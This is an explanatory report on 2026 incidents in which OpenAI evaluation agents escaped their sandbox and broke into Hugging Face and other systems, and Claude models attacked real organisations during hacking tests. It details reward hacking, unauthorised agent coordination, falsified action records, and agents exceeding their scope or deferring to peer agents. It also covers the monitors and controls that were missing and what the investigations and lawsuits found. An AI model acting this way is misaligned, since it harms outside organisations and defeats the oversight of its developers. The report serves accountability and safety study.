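| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production workers and gained high-level access to several clusters | Production credentials, four private code repositories, limited internal data and private benchmark files | Compromised platform |
| Hugging Face users | Logged in with exposed tokens | Uploaded datasets and created repositories | Misused accounts |
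| A Modal customer | Took control of the container behind an open application | Used it as a relay and base | Compromised application on an intact platform |
| A user of Organization 1 | Logged in with exposed credentials | Stored data and tools, and added a label to an existing repository | Misused account |
| Users of two unnamed services | Read from two accounts | OpenAI has not specified what they read | Misused accounts |
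| OpenAI | Took over its package server and a research cluster | Read 956 secrets, created accounts and altered stored software | Intrusion into the developer's own systems |

The agents also used public web tools such as text-sharing sites and screenshot services. OpenAI does not list a break-in at any of these. In its July update, OpenAI also mentions "a few accounts" that models accessed in other evaluations, but does not say what happened there.

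In the timeline that Schneier on Security quotes, Hugging Face writes that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. According to OpenAI's report, agents copied a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file back to OpenAI's own environment. They also put parts of the private data into public Hugging Face datasets, where outsiders could in principle have seen them.

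Hugging Face seems to have changed its wording after publication. The version in skybrian-links states outright that the five datasets held challenge solutions, and says the agents' base was on "a third-party provider's infrastructure". Willison quoted the same phrase on 28 July. By 3 August, the version on Schneier's blog attributed the base to "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider" and described the datasets more cautiously. The change makes it clearer that Modal itself had not failed.

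None of the owners had agreed to this, so CNews's word "unauthorised" is accurate. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988.

The plural in "other companies" is harder to justify. The agents clearly hacked one company, Hugging Face. They also hacked a Modal customer, but OpenAI doesn't identify it, and it could be a university group or a single researcher. Counting Modal itself would mean including a platform that both Modal and OpenAI describe as intact. A journalist who read that the agents had breached four other services could still have written "companies" in good faith. The models, however, all came from a single developer.

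### Where the August report corrected the July statement

OpenAI published its first statement a day after working out what had happened, and described its findings as preliminary. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted OpenAI's short update of 28 July with Hugging Face's 23 printed pages. The August report supplied most of the missing details and changed several parts of the earlier account.

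The biggest change between OpenAI's July statement and its August report was the starting date. The July statement suggested that the models had escaped once, during one evaluation. The August report traces unintended internet access back to 26 May and the takeover of the package server to 26 June, with OpenAI staff seeing signs of trouble both times. OpenAI also changed its account of how the models got out. In July, it described models moving through its network until they reached a machine with an internet connection, whereas in August it described agents making the package server send their requests for them.

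The July statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cited a conflicting Reuters report, whose sources said OpenAI had known nothing until Hugging Face published its disclosure. The August chronology supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI's own alarm revealed the intrusion into its network, but only three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to confirm that the intrusion and the attack were connected.

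OpenAI wrote in July that the models got test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database", but the detailed August report is mostly about private datasets and archives, and mentions only limited output from a database. It also describes a more serious incident at Modal than earlier descriptions did. The update of 28 July grouped the incident with accounts that models had entered using exposed credentials, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported access to a customer account. According to the August report, the agent exploited an application that needed no login and took control of the customer's container.

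Some of the July wording was accurate but easy to misread. The first statement called the stronger model "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to customers. A week later OpenAI said that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with this, but discloses that the other model, which reused the stolen signing key inside OpenAI on 19 July, came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release. OpenAI describes this model as distinct from Astra, with different later-stage training, and did not intend to release it either.

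## Why OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems

In its publications of 26 August 2026, OpenAI also discussed why its agents behaved as they did. The same day, two outside organisations published a study of the agents' reasoning: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. According to both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a hacking test, in many cases one that nobody could pass honestly.

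OpenAI names four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The first two largely explain why an agent would look outside its sandbox, and the last two explain how hundreds of agents came to attack the same company.

### Cheating that training had rewarded

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. About a decade ago OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Most reward hacks in current models are about as simple. For example, a model may find the answer on a public website.

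Some of the cheating in the training behind IM1, the main attacker, was much more elaborate. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this testing service, used it to access the library, and copied the library into its submission. It considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed, then went ahead. The scoring program gave the submission a good mark, so training made such behaviour more likely.

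In another training example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator powers over the machine, and used them to change the time. This also earned a reward. The task was faulty, and the scoring program could detect only that the post had the right time.

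This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to IM1. That is the best evidence that the July attack stemmed from training, but it is only a correlation from OpenAI's own records, which METR and Redwood could not check. OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed". A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, METR had called for investigations into how agents' motives arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed scope of METR's later work at OpenAI did not include that question.

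### Impossible tasks and long runs

Each ExploitGym task identifies a flaw in a program and requires the agent to retrieve the flag using only that flaw. Some of the flaws cannot be used to retrieve it. The agent that started July's main message board had a task in which the program discarded the output that the flaw affected, so no attack through that flaw could have retrieved anything. The benchmark's creators did not intend to set impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be turned into a working attack.

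According to Greenblatt, the creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's figure is lower. Its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so a model could have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route.

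Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved, which strongly suggests that the impossible tasks were not incidental.

Long runs added to the problem. To find the upper limit of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI gave the agents different amounts of reasoning, some far larger than its products offer. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find and use the message board. IM1's persistence is useful in a model that works on hard problems for days, but on a task with no solution, it led the agents to exhaust the permitted methods and then try methods that weren't permitted. OpenAI is now expanding the training that rewards a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

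### The agents' mistake about grading

Many of the agents already had the flag. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent suggested that agents could calculate the flag for any task from the benchmark's public materials. Another then extracted a real flag from its own target, and it matched the calculated one. According to Greenblatt, the agents developed this universal cheat in under four hours.

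OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct, so it would have accepted a calculated one, but the agents did not know this. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which describe a further check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. Their instructions also warned that any other approach would fail. So they expected a grader to search the record of their actions for the flag's first appearance and disqualify them if they had obtained it improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag.

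The agents were wrong about the stricter grader, but their inference was reasonable. One reader accused them of "confabulating" it in the comments on the METR and Redwood study, which was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Another replied that the public code does penalise an agent for first seeing the flag through an unintended path, and the first reader withdrew the word.

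The agents thought the flag was not enough, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Hundreds of them worked on replacing the target programs with versions that had a usable flaw, altering the records of their own actions, or interfering with the grading. About 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained small, successful tests of falsified records. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the grader they imagined. They needed to know more about how it worked, and hoped to find out from Hugging Face, among other places.

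According to OpenAI, in many cases agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, and the extra attacks did not improve their scores. The agents seem to have been trying to find out whether the way they had reached the answer would count.

OpenAI could perhaps have prevented the attack by telling the agents that only the flag mattered. But many of them would then probably have submitted calculated flags, which would have badly inflated OpenAI's measure of how well its models could hack.

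### How agents in separate sandboxes came to work together

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, as they did on the package server in May. These exchanges often began with a note an agent had written to remind itself of something.

In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training with the official tool, where cooperation is rewarded. IM1 was also partly trained while the first message board was running, so by July it had already been exposed to the idea of using a package server to exchange messages.

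The agents on the July board soon organised themselves. One took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and, having a much larger budget left, sent out hundreds of assignments. Greenblatt estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others specialised in finding credentials, looking for flaws or coordinating the rest. The agents did not always work together well. They overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to pause, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

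Some agents put the group's aims above their own by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their chances at their own task but might help the others learn about the grader. One volunteer wavered because it had budget left. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent decided to keep its promise, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

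The same deference had worse results for Hugging Face. An agent that was about to run code on the company's systems recognised that its instructions did not cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. It had accepted a message from another copy of the model in place of permission from OpenAI, which had no right to permit a break-in at another company.

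### What METR and Redwood could examine

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. The team traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and concluded that the transcripts covered the great majority of the relevant activity. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of IM1. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

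Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so three people could not read them in six days. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them, even though copies of Sol had played a small part in the attack. Sol made mistakes, and its summaries tended to adopt the agents' point of view. An agent had labelled a malicious change proposed to Hugging Face's private code as routine diagnostics, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. The team did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

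OpenAI also limited the inquiry. It restricted the period to the weeks around the attack, agreed to seven questions and kept the right to remove non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while the formal terms start it on 26 June. The investigators could not run IM1, which OpenAI had locked away. The inquiry did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

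Several LessWrong commenters argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to see more data. The investigators acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from opening up, but they stand by their conclusions.

The limits matter much more for the question of why IM1 was inclined to behave this way than for the findings about what the agents did and wrote. The team had much of the raw material on the agents' actions and writing, but almost all the evidence about why IM1 was inclined to act this way comes from OpenAI.

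### The motive for attacking Hugging Face

According to a summary by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI said in July that the models thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. Greenblatt reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

The evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. Sol read their reasoning and listed every motive it found, so one agent can appear in several rows.

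| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol assigned each agent one main motive, labeling about 60% as seeking the grader and 30% as seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. These two motives are also hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt might both contain a solution and show how the grader had treated it.

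The July account was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. It fits the start of the campaign, including the break-in at the Modal customer's application on 9 July. By 11 July many agents had calculated a flag and concluded that their task had no honest solution, so they had more reason to look for the grader's code than for an answer. OpenAI's August explanation still treats the search for solutions as a main cause, but adds that agents kept going because of the mistake about grading.

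Quite a few agents had no definite plan. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

### Agents that refused

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, though some did so only briefly. This is a better measure of participation than 700 out of 1,200, because the other 500 agents did not all decline to attack. Some had stopped running before it started, for instance.

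Most of the agents understood what they were doing. The investigators found frequent statements in the agents' reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and they found no agent that concluded the hacking was an intended part of it. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

But some agents refused. One that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers called it "clearly unethical" and did not join in. Another worked out that an account was uploading malicious datasets and decided to avoid it. OpenAI also found agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

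Other agents accepted some methods but rejected others. One found email credentials in the Modal customer's application and asked the board whether it could write politely to a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. This agent had itself found the Hugging Face tokens and built the first malicious dataset.

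No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone outside. A few agents declined to take part, but their refusals did not alert OpenAI or Hugging Face.

### The models' behaviour and the missing safeguards

Either the models' behaviour or the protections OpenAI left out could explain the incident. On the behavioural explanation, OpenAI had trained a model that cheated persistently, and that model broke into a company to get a better score. The rise in probing during training supports this, as does the evidence that agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws that a better-behaved model would not have looked for.

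Weaker safeguards are one explanation for the attack. OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented it. Its products surround a model with controlling software and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds. The July evaluation used much sparser instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym, and found that this rate can drop more than 100-fold under production conditions.

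The result is striking, but it is not clear exactly what it covers. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the drop to the setup used for ChatGPT. In the technical report, it names Codex, its coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI does not specify which model it tested, and it had stopped running IM1 by 25 July, so the figure may come from a different model. A 100-fold drop applied evenly to the 700 attackers would still leave seven. They would have had far less help from one another, but it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face tokens.

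OpenAI also had automated monitors that checked a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it had already used knowledge of the incident to improve them, so this estimate probably makes them look somewhat better than they are.

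An alert also needs someone to act on it. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the message board twice, in late May and on 27 June, but had not stopped it. A third warning from another monitor might not have led them to stop it either.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave off the filters that block hacking requests. The absence of monitors to detect an agent attacking the wrong company is harder to explain, because they would not have interfered with the measurement.

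The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI accepts both. The models' tendencies led agents to try to get out, and missing safeguards let the attempt get as far as it did. The 100-fold result suggests that how likely a model is to attack outsiders depends heavily on its instructions and surroundings, which is some evidence against the behaviour being a fixed trait.

### How far the models were out of control

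OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get round technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, also called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get.

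CNews's phrase "out of control" is accurate in the ordinary sense. OpenAI did not order the attack and did not know about it until a week after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. It had instructed each agent to work on only one flaw in one program. By the weekend of the break-in, many agents were taking their directions from other agents.

OpenAI could stop the agents, and the phrase would be wrong if it suggested otherwise. The company had taken the package server offline on 5 July, and it shut down ExploitGym once it understood the problem. An unexplained event also suggests that the agents could be stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Sol's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Greenblatt thinks an outside process probably killed them. Activity on the board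 then fell, and no hidden copies took over.

The agents also showed little sign of trying to deceive people. When they reasoned about hiding their actions, it was nearly always from an automated grader or security check. The investigators' searches found only rare and weak evidence of agents trying to escape human notice, though those searches relied on Sol and could have missed some.

The intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July is more troubling on this point, because an agent with enough administrator access there might be able to interfere with a shutdown. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover that day.

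### The lawsuit and OpenAI's changes

Officials had adopted the safeguards explanation before either investigation was published. On 3 August a group of 15 states accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", in the words of the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's security tools had flagged the agents in June and its responders had looked into it, so "complete" goes too far, but the company failed in how it handled the warning.

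California sued OpenAI on 16 November, more than two months after the CNews article. The state alleges that OpenAI "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). It also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

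California's central allegation is that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. According to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), the state claims that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed way without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", but he doesn't define an incident in the remarks Wells quotes. He also objected to explanations that focus on the models: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

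The state can use the warnings of May and June in its case, along with OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on 7 July. In OpenAI's favour, it had repaired the package server before restarting the tests, and the leaders who handled the repair did not know about the message board. Their lack of knowledge may not help OpenAI in court, however, because the state's complaint is partly about the company's internal culture.

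OpenAI's reply, as Wells reports it, is that it has improved safety since the summer, but the suit is about what it should have foreseen in July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It bars its riskiest workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Responders are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have stopped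 the evaluation two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

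## Claude models enter the systems of three organisations

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The first full account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July explanation, but it came out a day too late for CNews's report.

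### The search through old test runs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking evaluations for cases where a model had got online from an environment that should have been sealed. The company started reading transcripts on Thursday 23 July, found suspicious ones that day and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside testing company whose environment the models had been using. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed a break-in.

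The search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of them involved a break-in: four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, all into the same organisation's systems, one run of Claude Mythos 5, and one run of a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Willison (2026) called the incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in but "less impressive", and noted that the earliest dated from April.

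That means a break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic looked for break-ins only after a competitor had reported one. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter of 2 September that nothing in Anthropic's answers to his earlier questions suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026).

### Irregular's test environment

All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines in Irregular's environment could reach the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

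The false statement made it harder to tell a real system from a mock one. Hacking exercises often contain realistic websites and companies, so a convincing target does not prove that anything is wrong. A model that has been told it is offline can also explain whatever looks like the real internet as part of the exercise. But that explanation gets less plausible as the evidence against it builds up, and some of these runs went on for more than a thousand actions.

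The models had been through Anthropic's ordinary safety training, but the company tested them without the filters and monitoring that it adds to its public products. Anthropic said that these safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could check this while it withheld the logs.

Both companies contributed to the failure. Irregular built the environment and chose a name for a fictional company that happened to match a real one. Anthropic wrote the instructions. Either could have tested the connection beforehand or watched the logs as the models worked. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm was still investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Axios corrected its story to clarify that, by Anthropic's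 account, the models had not "escaped".

Irregular also worked for other developers. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had let the model access the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with a matching name

Opus 4.7's task was to find the name of a particular user of a chat application that belonged to a fictional company. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target and never found the name. It then looked for anything else the fictional company might own. It found a real company with a nearly identical name and a web application on the public internet, and attacked the application instead.

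This closely resembles the Fennel Shoes accident, except that Opus 4.7 realised the business was real. Its reasoning described the site as a real website and its 433 users as real people. The model came to recognise this in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic considered this the most harmful of the three incidents. In the four runs, Claude extracted passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded every user's email address, copied users' chat histories and probably deleted somebody's account. It continued until the company's server stopped responding.

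### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Mythos 5 is a later relative of Mythos Preview, the model that emailed a researcher from outside its sandbox. Its task was to hack another fictional company, and inside the simulation it found setup instructions for that company's new developers. These listed a software package to install from PyPI, the public registry where programmers share Python code. No package of that name existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one, expecting the fictional company to install it.

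Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended some version of this trick. But the PyPI that Mythos 5 could reach was the real one, and publishing there required an account, which needed an email address, which seemed to need a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a number, including searching for cryptocurrency, but failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Anthropic said in July that a human player would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

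Mythos 5 had considered the possibility early on. It reasoned that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued itself out of the worry. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. (A model learns from text collected before its release, so the true date can look to it like the future.)

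The package was online for just under an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. At one firm, the scanner leaked its access credentials to the model, which used them to get into the firm's live database.

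Mythos 5 had not identified or targeted this firm when it published the package. When the scanners started installing its code, it misidentified them as scripted characters in the exercise. It continued until the session timed out, when it was preparing another malicious package.

### The research model and its neighbours

The third model is roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its assigned target as intended until the test environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model then searched for the target and ended up on the public internet. According to Casar's letter, this incident happened in June.

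Unlike the other two, the research model investigated whether its surroundings were real. It spent about 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) on the question and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned around 9,000 possible targets and decided that the machines near its missing target belonged to other players in the same competition, when in fact they belonged to unrelated organisations. The model broke into one company's application, downloaded files and left behind a script for controlling the machine remotely.

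The model later came across the company's name, recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and ended the attack without being prompted. It was the only one of the three models in the July disclosure that stopped because the target was real.

### How the July disclosure fits the CNews sentence

The English-language press described these events in much the same words as CNews. On 31 July Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic's models had "hacked into three other organizations during testing", and mentioned OpenAI's attack on "another company" in the same sentence. A journalist looking for a line of background for a story about Hinton could easily have written CNews's version after reading that or a similar report. Dozens of outlets carried the news, so the resemblance doesn't show that CNews used Fortune.

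Anthropic's disclosure adds a second developer to the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which fits CNews's phrase «нескольких технологических гигантов» ("several technology giants"). It also clearly involves more than one victim, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. Anthropic mostly writes "organizations", but it describes a company with a web application, a security company and a company with an online application, so all three can count as CNews's "other companies". The break-ins happened during evaluations rather than training, and none of the owners had agreed to them.

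"Out of control" is the doubtful part of CNews's description. The Claude models had no barrier to break through, and they kept working on the exercise they had been given. The phrase is fair if they had good evidence that the companies were real and carried on anyway, but "misdirected" would be more accurate if they mistook real companies for mock ones. Anthropic changed its position on this question between July and September.

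### Anthropic's first judgement

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools. An operational failure is a mistake by the people who set up or supervise the test, such as leaving a connection open. An alignment failure occurs when the model itself does something its developer would not want, even though it could have recognised this.

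The argument for the operational reading was that Anthropic had told the models to hack something, told them that everything around them was simulated, and accidentally put real companies within reach. A model that believed its instructions would see nothing wrong in attacking whatever it found. Anthropic contrasted this with OpenAI's case, where the agents had used an unknown flaw to get out of a closed sandbox. It also pointed out that the newest of its three models had stopped once it understood the situation.

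Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to explain, because the model knew that its target was real. Anthropic said the model kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge. That is possible in principle, since businesses sometimes invite hackers to test their live systems, but by Anthropic's own account the model gave this reason in only two of the four runs. Assuming permission is also a different mistake from believing that a company is imaginary, and the false statement about internet access can explain that belief much better than it can explain the assumption of permission.

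The July post was more balanced than its conclusion. It acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, "regardless of what it believed", and cautioned against inferring much from three uncontrolled cases.

Casar focused on Mythos 5. He was troubled that the model had correctly recognised that it might be about to carry out a real attack, then reasoned itself out of that conclusion. He also complained in his letter that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments on what the models believed without giving the results, and had not fully answered whether there were incidents besides these three.

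By then Anthropic had already changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes the incidents as a failure of operational security and as two alignment problems. The first is motivated reasoning, which here means interpreting evidence to keep a convenient belief. The second is a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company still regarded the test setup as a contributing cause and said its investigation was unfinished.

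The August post also reported that Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Anthropic now asks testing partners to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to watch each run as it happens. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still works as a rule if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake.

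In Fortune on 2 September, Nolan (2026) described the training pause as a response to "concerns over rogue agent attacks". So in the week before the CNews article, both the press and Anthropic were treating the models' conduct as part of the problem. The article's statement on 8 September that such models had gone out of control did not contradict the developer.

### The date of the September assessment

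Anthropic published its full alignment assessment on Wednesday 9 September. The copy on its website is undated, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company published it "on Wednesday", and Anthropic corrected two details in the assessment on 10 September. The previous Wednesday, 2 September, is very unlikely because Casar was still asking that day when a full report would appear, and Anthropic had promised one "in the coming weeks" only two days earlier.

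CNews published its article on the morning of 8 September, so it could not have drawn on the assessment or meant the fourth incident, even though that incident happened first. The assessment doesn't help identify the incidents CNews meant, but it does provide later evidence about whether "out of control" was a fair description.

### The fourth incident, with an early Claude Opus 4.6

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6 saved partway through its development. Anthropic's July search had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a batch. SecurityWeek reports that the company found these in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluation group that had also investigated OpenAI.

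Opus 4.6 made its own exercise impossible by giving its target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's, which left the target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to end the task with a command provided for that purpose, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run.

Because it could not quit, it kept looking for the target and found the same way onto the internet that the research model would later use. It got into an outside party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it used up its token budget. In its reasoning, it almost never considered that the machine might have nothing to do with the exercise, and it never considered whether it had permission.

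Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic answered Casar's question a week after his letter, reporting one more incident than it had admitted to in July.

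Irregular had built the environments for all four. The Next Web concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations rather than in four separate model failures. This is a good explanation of how all four models got internet access, but it does much less to explain why they attacked what they found there. The Next Web itself notes that Mythos 5 had defended its false premise against contrary evidence.

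### What the replays showed about the models' reasoning

Anthropic's main new evidence came from replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, sometimes after editing what it had just seen, and counted how often it continued the attack. They also interrupted the replays to ask it questions. These methods have weaknesses because a replayed model inherits all the earlier actions in the transcript, its answers varied with the phrasing of the question, and the company relied on AI graders to sort most of the results. Comparisons between two versions of the same replay are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

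The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because they show that the model could recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the task. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled its evidence that way only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

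The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to decide to publish the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model noted that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, just as often as before. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

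A milder interpretation is that a model can admit something might be real and still think it very unlikely. When the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model's beliefs mattered to some extent, but it took an unmistakable statement to change its behaviour.

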